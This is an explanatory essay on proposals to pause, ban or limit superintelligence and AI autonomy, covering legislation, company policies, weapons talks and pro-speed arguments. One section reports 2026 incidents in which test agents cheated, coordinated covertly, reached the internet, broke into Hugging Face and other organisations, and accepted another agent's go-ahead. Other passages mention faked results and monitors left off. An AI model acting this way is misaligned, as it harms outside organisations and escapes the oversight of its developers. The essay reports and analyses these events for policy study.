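The pause in the House bill is instead based on compute. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. A president who disliked the department therefore could not end the pause by leaving its posts empty. After the pause, developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get final approval before a public release.

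The penalties resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what Sanders calls the "corporate death penalty", which HK01 describes as forced dissolution and confiscation of assets. Employees who don't make the decisions could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years.

Some AI company employees support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Other people who worry about superintelligence do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

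Neither bill has passed. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The day after the Democrats' midterm victory in November, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona congresswoman who helped introduce the House bill, urged her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda. On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive his in January.

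The prospects of the bill to ban AI superintelligence remain poor while Donald Trump is president. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". He was, however, using the word as a new name for AI in general. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

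Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two narrower proposals. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones, until federal safeguards are in place. The FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

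### Thresholds inside the companies

AI developers have written conditional limits of their own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has two capability levels, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development because it could do damage before anyone outside the company used it.

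GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model would reach this level, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities. The threshold changed how OpenAI handled and sold Astra but did not stop the company from building it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the same abilities might have made the model illegal.

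Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new policy also takes account of what rivals are doing, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still publishes risk reports and safety plans.

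Later that year, people inside the industry called for a slowdown, including in an employees' letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

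*Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that both companies went further on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve successor models. He also called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. A speed limit gives evaluators more time to examine each model, but it doesn't set a level of capability at which development must stop.

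Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a threshold. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each level. All developers would follow the same standards, so that the careful ones don't fall behind. The next day, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, unveiled the company's Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone can download and modify.

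### Who judges safety, and what happens without proof

Sanders wants a ban on superintelligence with no procedure for lifting it. Congress could repeal the ban, but a developer with excellent evidence of safety would have nowhere to submit that evidence. OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, also say they want to limit superintelligence, but they expect to build it in stages and want to control how people reach it.

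The Statement falls in between, since it would lift the prohibition only if scientists and the public agreed. This gives outsiders the decision, but it is unclear how they would make it. If 80% of researchers thought a system safe and 20% expected a catastrophe, people would disagree about whether that was a broad consensus. Many of the researchers who know most about frontier models also work for the companies that would profit from a favourable answer.

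OpenAI's own leaders decide whether its safeguards are sufficient, after an internal safety group advises them. They know the model better than anyone outside the company, but they stand to lose a lot from a delay. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help with this conflict of interest if they could see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The redactions in METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggest that this could be difficult. An evaluator who can observe a project but not stop it also has less power than a drug regulator.

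The positions differ most if safety is never proven. The Statement's prohibition would then last indefinitely, which its signatories presumably accept. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would in theory stay at the last level they had shown to be safe. But a company that writes its own standard can revise it, and has a strong reason to if it expects a rival to continue.

Several company leaders have made their support for a slowdown depend on what their rivals do. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. Amodei said something similar about other countries in February. The Statement sets different conditions, safety and consent, for resuming development. An international agreement could satisfy Hassabis and Amodei as soon as it took effect.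 Developers might still have no proof that superintelligence was safe, and they would have to decide how long to wait.

### Whether the argument assumes the danger

Critics object that the case assumes its own conclusion, because its supporters ask people to imagine a system that can outwit everyone and then to agree that such a system is dangerous. The Sanders–Casar bill is especially open to this objection, because it defines superintelligence partly as the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. Any system that meets this part of the definition is necessarily dangerous, so the definition can't be evidence that AI more capable than humans would be dangerous.

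An AI system could be far better than people at medicine and mathematics without having harmful goals or any tendency to resist instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a separate argument that training would produce harmful goals, and they draw part of it from evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who liked sweet, energy-rich food, and humans went on to invent sweeteners that contain almost no energy. A process that selects for one result can produce creatures that want something else. The analogy does not show how far an AI system's goals would differ from those its developers intended, and developers can examine and retrain the system many times before they release it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that retraining helps only while the system is too weak to resist or mislead its developers.

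The numbered argument requires less than this, only a chance of permanent catastrophe that is too large to ignore. MIRI reasons the same way when it asks how governments should respond if the risk of extinction is "only" 10%. The Associated Press reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four, though a very bad outcome need not mean extinction. These figures are opinions, and there is no record of past superintelligences to check them against. The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents will sometimes break rules and hide it, which is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it does little to establish whether the chance of a permanent catastrophe is 1% or 50%.

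The strength of the case depends heavily on the estimated risk. In the earlier calculation, a 10% risk justified a delay that gave up as much as 9% of the value of success. If the risk were one in 10,000, even a delay that removed it completely would justify giving up only 0.01% of that value. So the objection does not defeat the case for a limit, but it means supporters must defend their estimate of the danger as well as their view of who carries the burden of proof.

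### Whether anyone could prove safety

Another objection is that no developer could ever prove a superintelligent system safe, so a conditional prohibition would be permanent. Engineers cannot prove that an airliner will never crash, so regulators instead ask for evidence that crashes will be extremely rare.

The Statement calls for broad scientific consensus rather than proof. Scientists have reached such a consensus about other unlikely catastrophes. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that its particle collisions might destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years without destroying it. This argument persuaded nearly every physicist who examined it, though it was not a mathematical proof.

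There is no similar evidence from nature about superintelligence, so developers would need another kind. Testing alone would take an enormous number of trials. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take 3 million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. The result would be worthless if the system behaved differently when it recognised a test. Developers would also need to understand how the system works internally well enough to predict its behaviour, much as engineers can predict how a bridge will behave without repeatedly breaking it.

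Supporters of a conditional prohibition can accept this, as MIRI seems to, given its willingness to wait decades. They think the difficulty of showing that superintelligence is safe is a reason not to build it yet. OpenAI's standard of "sufficient safeguards" is much easier to meet, partly because it doesn't specify how much evidence is sufficient. A legislature could choose a standard in between, such as a maximum acceptable risk, with an independent body to judge whether a developer has stayed within it. A supporter who thinks no evidence would be enough is arguing for a permanent ban, and has to justify giving up whatever good a safe superintelligence could do.

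## The case for a limit on autonomy

Supporters of a limit on autonomy would let AI become very capable as long as it does not act on its own. A system could design a drug or find a weakness in a bank's software, but a person would decide whether to give anyone the drug or act on the weakness. Developers would have to show that people can refuse what the system proposes and stop what it has started, rather than prove that a superintelligent system is safe to leave unsupervised, which may be impossible.

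### Levels of control and what they put at risk

Four researchers at Hugging Face made this case in February 2025, seventeen months before OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade agents by how much of a running program the AI model controls, whereas Feng and colleagues' five levels depend on the user's role. A shop that handles complaints with AI could use any of the levels in Mitchell's scale:

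| Level | What the model controls | What people control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only the text it produces | The whole program | Summarises a complaint for an employee |
| Router | Which existing path the program takes | How each function works | Sends the complaint to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the functions do | Fills in the refund form and picks the amount |
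| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, in what order, and when to stop | Which functions exist | Checks the order, pays the refund and closes the case |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing for certain | Writes a program that alters the shop's order records |

The last step, to full autonomy, matters most to Mitchell and colleagues. At the first four levels, developers write every function, so they can leave out the dangerous ones. If the shop's software has no function for changing order records, a multi-step agent cannot change them. A fully autonomous agent can write the missing function itself, and safeguards cover only what the developers anticipated.

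Mitchell and colleagues then gathered claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values. They judge that risk rises with autonomy for nine of these (accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness). For the other five (assistance, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), more autonomy could bring both more benefit and more risk. For example, an agent that guides a blind person up a busy staircase is more helpful if it needs fewer instructions, but an agent that can do a whole job may put someone out of work.

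Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy, but they grow as autonomy increases. When a simple processor gets a fact wrong, it produces one wrong sentence, which a person may catch. A multi-step agent may base its next ten actions on the same mistake. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the agent has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

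Other risks come from the access an agent needs to be useful. An agent that can buy things for its user needs a way to spend her money, so it could also empty her account. Safety worries the researchers most, because actions that are harmless individually can be harmful together, and nobody can write a rule against every combination in advance. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error.

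Mitchell and colleagues argue from examples. They did not count accidents at each level of autonomy, and they give no way to weigh a gain in efficiency against a loss of privacy. They also conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit", although they list several benefits that grow with autonomy. Both claims can be true only if a multi-step agent already provides nearly all of the benefit, which they do not show.

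The paper's definition is also hard to apply because it differs between the text and the table. In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but in the table it is any agent that writes and runs new code, which would include the coding agents many programmers now use every day. The text's narrower definition would make a coding agent in a sealed test environment acceptable, so safety would depend on how well the environment is sealed.

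### A system that predicts but has no goals

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who called for the 2023 pause, and his colleagues would remove an AI's goals as well as its freedom to act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it. One part of the system produces theories that could account for the data, and another uses them to estimate how likely an answer is. If a doctor asked about a patient's rash, the system might put the chance of a particular infection at 70%, but it would not try to cure the patient or make its answer come true.

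Keeping such a system free of goals takes some care, because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a system predicts that a bank will fail and customers believe it, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A developer who rewarded the system for accurate forecasts would then be rewarding it for causing bank failures. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the system on an objective that does not depend on its interactions with the real world, and asking it only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody read the forecast.

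Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for a Scientist AI. It could help researchers make discoveries. It could act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent by estimating whether an action would cause harm and blocking it if the risk were too high. It could also help people build smarter AI, including superintelligence, which the group considers particularly dangerous to attempt with agents. So they do not object to superintelligence as such. Their 2025 paper is a research plan, though, and it is uncertain whether a system without goals could match an agent at the hardest work.

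Autonomy is also one of the three properties, along with generality and intelligence, that Anthony Aguirre considers dangerous in combination. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be far better than any biologist at that task, but it can't run a company. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on the road. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject still needs someone to act on the answers. A system with all three properties could do most of what a person does without human help, and it would have many more ways to get around anyone who tried to stop it. Under Aguirre's argument, developers could still improve any two of the three. But a company with a general and intelligent chatbot might reach the combination he fears just by giving the chatbot tools.

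### The precedent of autonomous weapons

Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about limiting autonomy in weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person activates an autonomous weapon, which then attacks whatever its sensors match to a stored description of a target. The person may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. A drone whose pilot chooses every target from a distance is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

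Campaigners want a ban on weapons that people cannot "meaningfully" control. Governments have not agreed on what meaningful control is, but the laws of war suggest a minimum. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These judgements depend on who is in the area at the time, so the person responsible needs to know roughly what the weapon will do and where.

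A limit on autonomy can still allow a weapon to fire without a person approving each shot. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended limiting what autonomous weapons can target, where and for how long they can attack, and their use near civilians. It also recommended supervision by someone who can switch the weapon off. A ship's defences that fire at incoming missiles for ten minutes on the open sea could meet these conditions, but a drone that spends a day searching a city for anyone who looks like a soldier could not. The ICRC wants to ban outright any autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict.

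The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers mines and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states backed a United Nations committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. At the convention's review conference in Geneva the next month, about 100 countries supported binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists seven that formally proposed negotiating them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico. But any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules.

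The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, the same phrase it had used about the previous review conference five years earlier (ICRC, 2021).

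The talks on autonomous weapons give supporters of a limit a well-developed idea of human control. They also show that a large majority of governments can favour a limit, but that a majority achieves little when the countries with the most advanced weapons can each refuse. The case against these weapons is partly moral, because even a weapon that never hit the wrong person would leave a machine deciding whom to kill. Few people have a similar moral objection to software that books a hotel.

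### AI agents that left their tests in 2026

The ICRC had a new reason for urgency in November, pointing out in a statement in ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) that AI systems had begun to show they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. The largest known example is the attack on Hugging Face in July.

To test how well its models could break into software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another and reached the internet. Although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face,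 they got into its systems, ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, which sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had obtained by cheating. In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

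An AI agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but stopped because it recognised that this was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission and continued. It still waited for approval, but accepted it from another AI rather than a human. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

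OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot." CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blames a failure of alignment (training a model to pursue what its developers intend) as much as a failure of security. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. This may comfort people who fear a malicious machine, but it also means that agents can do serious damage while just trying to pass a test.

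OpenAI had left out some of the protections that its customers' agents have. It later found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this test. OpenAI's monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody had turned it on for these tests. Staff had also noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

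For METR's investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which limited the inquiry to a short period around the attack and could redact non-public information. METR says its report discloses any other removals that were important to its conclusions. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Virginia congressman Suhas Subramanyam, who thinks the attack was unprecedented but cannot be sure because companies report such incidents voluntarily. He wants to make reporting compulsory.

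OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with a testing contractor.

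The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and continued. Mythos 5 noted that publishing malicious software would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published software that ran on 15 real computers. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic thinks this may mean that more advanced models behave better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its AI-assisted search had missed.

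Anthropic considers its incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta also blamed misconfigured tests for their own incidents, and that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have affected. But Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*) that many in his field would see Anthropic's mistakes as "sloppy", and that an ordinary security company might face lawsuits over them. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

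Sharma (2026) observes in *From chatbots to hackers* that most of the 2026 incidents happened in deliberately difficult hacking tests, sometimes with weakened safeguards. They are therefore poor evidence of how often an agent that books travel will break into something, but better evidence that developers lose control of agents in practice as well as in theory. People who want to limit capability and people who want to limit autonomy can both cite them. OpenAI had already restricted what its agents could do on their own, and the agents got past the restrictions because they were so capable. Those who want to limit capability will conclude that rules about autonomy fail against a capable enough system, while those who want to limit autonomy will answer that nobody was watching and that the monitoring OpenAI already had would have caught the agents in time.

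### Whether agents will replace tools

The main objection to this position is that people will not stick to it. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to illustrate what he called "tool AI". The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought even very advanced AI could work as a tool, because programmers can separate the calculation from the action.

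Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two reasons to doubt that tools would last. The first is economic. Suppose an AI system takes ten minutes to do a job and a person takes one minute to check it. Removing the check makes the process only 10% faster. If a better system does the job in one minute, removing the check doubles the speed, and if it does the job in one second, the check takes up nearly all the time. So the better the AI becomes, the more a company and its competitors gain by dropping human approval. Gwern's example is high-speed share trading, where a firm that waited for a person would lose to firms that didn't.

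The second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to just answer. It can also decide which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a hard question. A doctor who can choose each test after seeing the last result will usually reach a diagnosis with fewer tests than one who must order them all at the start. In Gwern's view, a company that restricts itself to tools will get worse advice and act more slowly.

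Two related arguments suggest that an AI built as a tool may not stay one, even if its owner wants it to. *Tools want to become agents* describes an owner asking such an AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the owner's resources. The most useful resource is often the AI itself, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its engineers intend this.

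Supporters of a limit can reply that the economic argument is about what companies will do without a law. If every firm must require human approval, none is at a disadvantage for doing so. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. The supporters' reply works best within one country. Between countries, each government has the same reason to cheat that a company has, and the weapons talks show how hard it is to agree on a common rule.

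The argument about intelligence is less closely tied to dangerous autonomy. Most of the helpful actions Gwern lists, such as choosing which examples to learn from, take place inside the system or its training. A developer could allow all of these and still forbid the system to send an email or spend money. A law could also set its limit at one of the many degrees of autonomy between only giving advice and acting without supervision.

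The history of AI since 2016 partly supports each side. Developers trained the first large language models to predict a fixed collection of text, and the models became surprisingly capable without taking any actions in the world, which supports Karnofsky and Bengio. But developers then improved the models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and turned them into agents because customers wanted agents. OpenAI found that its agents cheated more and more during one of the training runs behind the July model, and that the training then reinforced the cheating.

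Gwern also raises the concern that an AI that only predicts could contain something like an agent. He considered this mostly theoretical until he saw how well the language model GPT-3 could imitate an agent. To predict what a ruthless negotiator would write next, a model has to work out what a ruthless negotiator would do. Predicting the negotiator's actions is different from pursuing the negotiator's goals, but a user could turn the model into an agent in an afternoon by connecting its predictions to an email account. A limit on autonomy therefore has to restrict what people do with a model as well as how developers build it.

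### When people stop checking

A rule that requires human approval also relies on the human reading what she approves. People are bad at watching for rare events, such as a harmful action by a reliable agent. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like hand and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual, a task much like watching a radar screen. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

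Help from a machine can make this worse. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed more of the events it failed to point out. Some also followed its advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. A 2006 review led by Heleen van der Sijs found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the safety alerts in systems for prescribing drugs. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but a doctor who dismisses dozens of useless warnings a day can easily dismiss a useful one.

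Gwern adds that people lose the skill needed to check a machine, like drivers who follow directions without knowing the way. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. As the programs improved, the human partners increasingly lost games by interfering or clicking on the wrong square. Gwern also cites signs that American drone operators were becoming rubber stamps because of their workload, though these come largely from journalism rather than measurement.

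The July incident shows how large the task could become. The agents wrote 70,000 messages in under six days, and a person spending ten seconds on each would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them. METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI models, which often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning too readily. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, described the AI analysis as "very credulous".

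This research suggests asking for a person's approval rarely, when the decision matters and the person has time to think. For everything else, designers can use limits that don't need anyone's attention, such as a spending cap, a deadline or an account without access to customer records. The ICRC's limits on where and how long a weapon may operate work in the same way.

Designers can also choose what happens when a person does nothing. Under OpenAI's new rules for its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A tired or uncertain employee then stops the agent instead of letting it continue. But an agent works fast enough to do a lot in 30 minutes, and OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger automatic shutdowns without human approval.

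## The case against a set limit

People who oppose a set limit on AI often have little else in common. Some think delay causes avoidable deaths and slows economic growth, or would let China take the lead. Others think a cap on development targets the wrong part of the problem, or that talk of rebellious machines distracts from the harm AI already does. Several also believe the public got its fear of AI from films.

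### The case for speed

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, made the case for developing AI quickly in a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He argues that human intelligence has improved almost everything people care about and that AI can add to it, so developing AI is "a moral obligation". He also expects economic growth, because when machines make goods cheaper, people can spend more on other things, and new industries hire the workers that the machines replaced. Hagy (2023) describes Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, which urges readers to get over their fear of Prometheus, Frankenstein and the Terminator. The manifesto also says it is a form of murder when people die because someone slowed down AI that could have saved them.

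Parts of Andreessen's 2023 essay have aged badly. He wrote that AI has no goals and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will", but developers now sell agents that pursue a goal for days. Industry leaders still make his economic argument, which does not depend on these claims.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use, so he gains from fast adoption. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he calls the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and says that scaring workers and companies away from AI is the greater danger. He is more moderate in PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang critiques well respected people*, where he accepts that the pessimists say some "very sensible things" but worries that constant talk of doom discourages investment that would make AI safer.

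The White House mostly agrees with Huang, as Trump's speech to the United Nations suggested, and wants companies to adopt AI quickly. But according to Axios, it also treats some of the most advanced systems as a national-security risk, so it does not oppose every restriction.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now runs AMI Labs, opposes a slowdown too. 박 reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026) that LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building a jet. The comparison partly supports his opponents, who want regulators to approve advanced AI the way they approve aircraft.

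All three men suspect that big companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. Andreessen compares these companies to the bootleggers of the 1920s, who profited from the American ban on alcohol that Baptists had supported on moral grounds. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that LeCun worries more about this than about extinction. The objection is strongest against expensive approval procedures, which start-ups cannot afford. It is weaker against a cap on training compute, because only the richest companies can train a model large enough to exceed the cap.

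### What a ten-year delay would cost

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence (Bostrom, 2026)* quantifies the harm of delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about AI, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

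In his simplest model, people alive today would live another 40 years on average. With superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. If building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

The model behind the 97% figure only compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, so Bostrom is not recommending that level of risk. When he allows safety research to lower the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years. It is longest when the initial risk is high and research progresses slowly but steadily. It is shorter if research is fast, because little risk soon remains, or if research achieves nothing, because waiting would not help. For many of the parameter values he tries, the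 best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, about 620 million people would die during the ten-year delay at the current death rate.

Suppose that a safe superintelligence would have saved all of them, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people alive. Suppose also that ten years of research would lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%.

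| Assumption | Lives lost by waiting | Expected lives saved by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 620 million | 83 million | Build now |
| The same, but AI would prevent only a quarter of deaths | 155 million | 83 million | Build now |
| 100 billion future people also count | 620 million | 1.08 billion | Wait |

Being less optimistic about medicine does not change the answer, but counting future people does. Someone who counts only people alive today would need the delay to cut the risk by about 7.5 percentage points, so a fall from 10% to 1% would narrowly justify the wait.

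Bostrom's work shows how much depends on this assumption. In his 2026 paper, he considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. In 2003, he counted future generations and found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction.

Both ways of counting have critics. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationist position he sees in Bostrom's new paper "abhorrent". Readers discussing *Optimal timing for superintelligence* object that living people want more than extra years for themselves, and may also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. On the other side, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, the victims would be the eight billion people alive today, because the AIs would still have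 a future. That supports moving faster only if a future without humans is worth about as much as one with them.

Waiting also has dangers. If nuclear war or an engineered disease had a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, and superintelligence would have prevented it, waiting ten years would add about one percentage point of risk. That would cancel the whole benefit in the example, even for someone who gives weight to future people.

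### The race with China

In his essay, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. He thinks the Chinese government sees AI as a way to control its population and would export that use to other countries. He therefore argues that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can. Huang made a milder version of the argument in July 2026, when he warned that overreaction could weaken America's competitive edge.

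The argument has become more urgent as Chinese models have improved. That month the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi model by training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation. The Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions against companies that do this on an industrial scale.

If Kratsios is right, an American pause would also slow Moonshot somewhat, because the company would have no better American model to copy. But Chinese companies could still do their own research and use the time to catch up. The United States would lose more of its lead if Chinese progress relies little on copying, but outsiders can't easily measure how much it does.

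The AI race is mainly an argument against a limit that binds only one country. MIRI's draft treaty would also bind China, so critics who oppose it on strategic grounds need another reason, usually that China would cheat and nobody could catch it in time. The race argument also assumes that the winner could control the AI it built. If a superintelligence would escape anyone's control, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, it makes little difference which country builds it first. People who disagree about the race therefore often do so because they disagree about whether control is possible.

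### Resilience instead of a cap

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the idea of AI as a separate species that people must contain. They call AI "normal" because they think people will adopt it gradually and can adapt to it as they did to electricity and the internet. They also call those technologies normal, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

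In their view, most of AI's effects depend on deployment rather than on what a model can do in a laboratory. A hospital that wants to use a new model has to buy a product built on it, change how its doctors work and satisfy regulators. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects the largest changes to take decades, which would give society many chances to correct mistakes.

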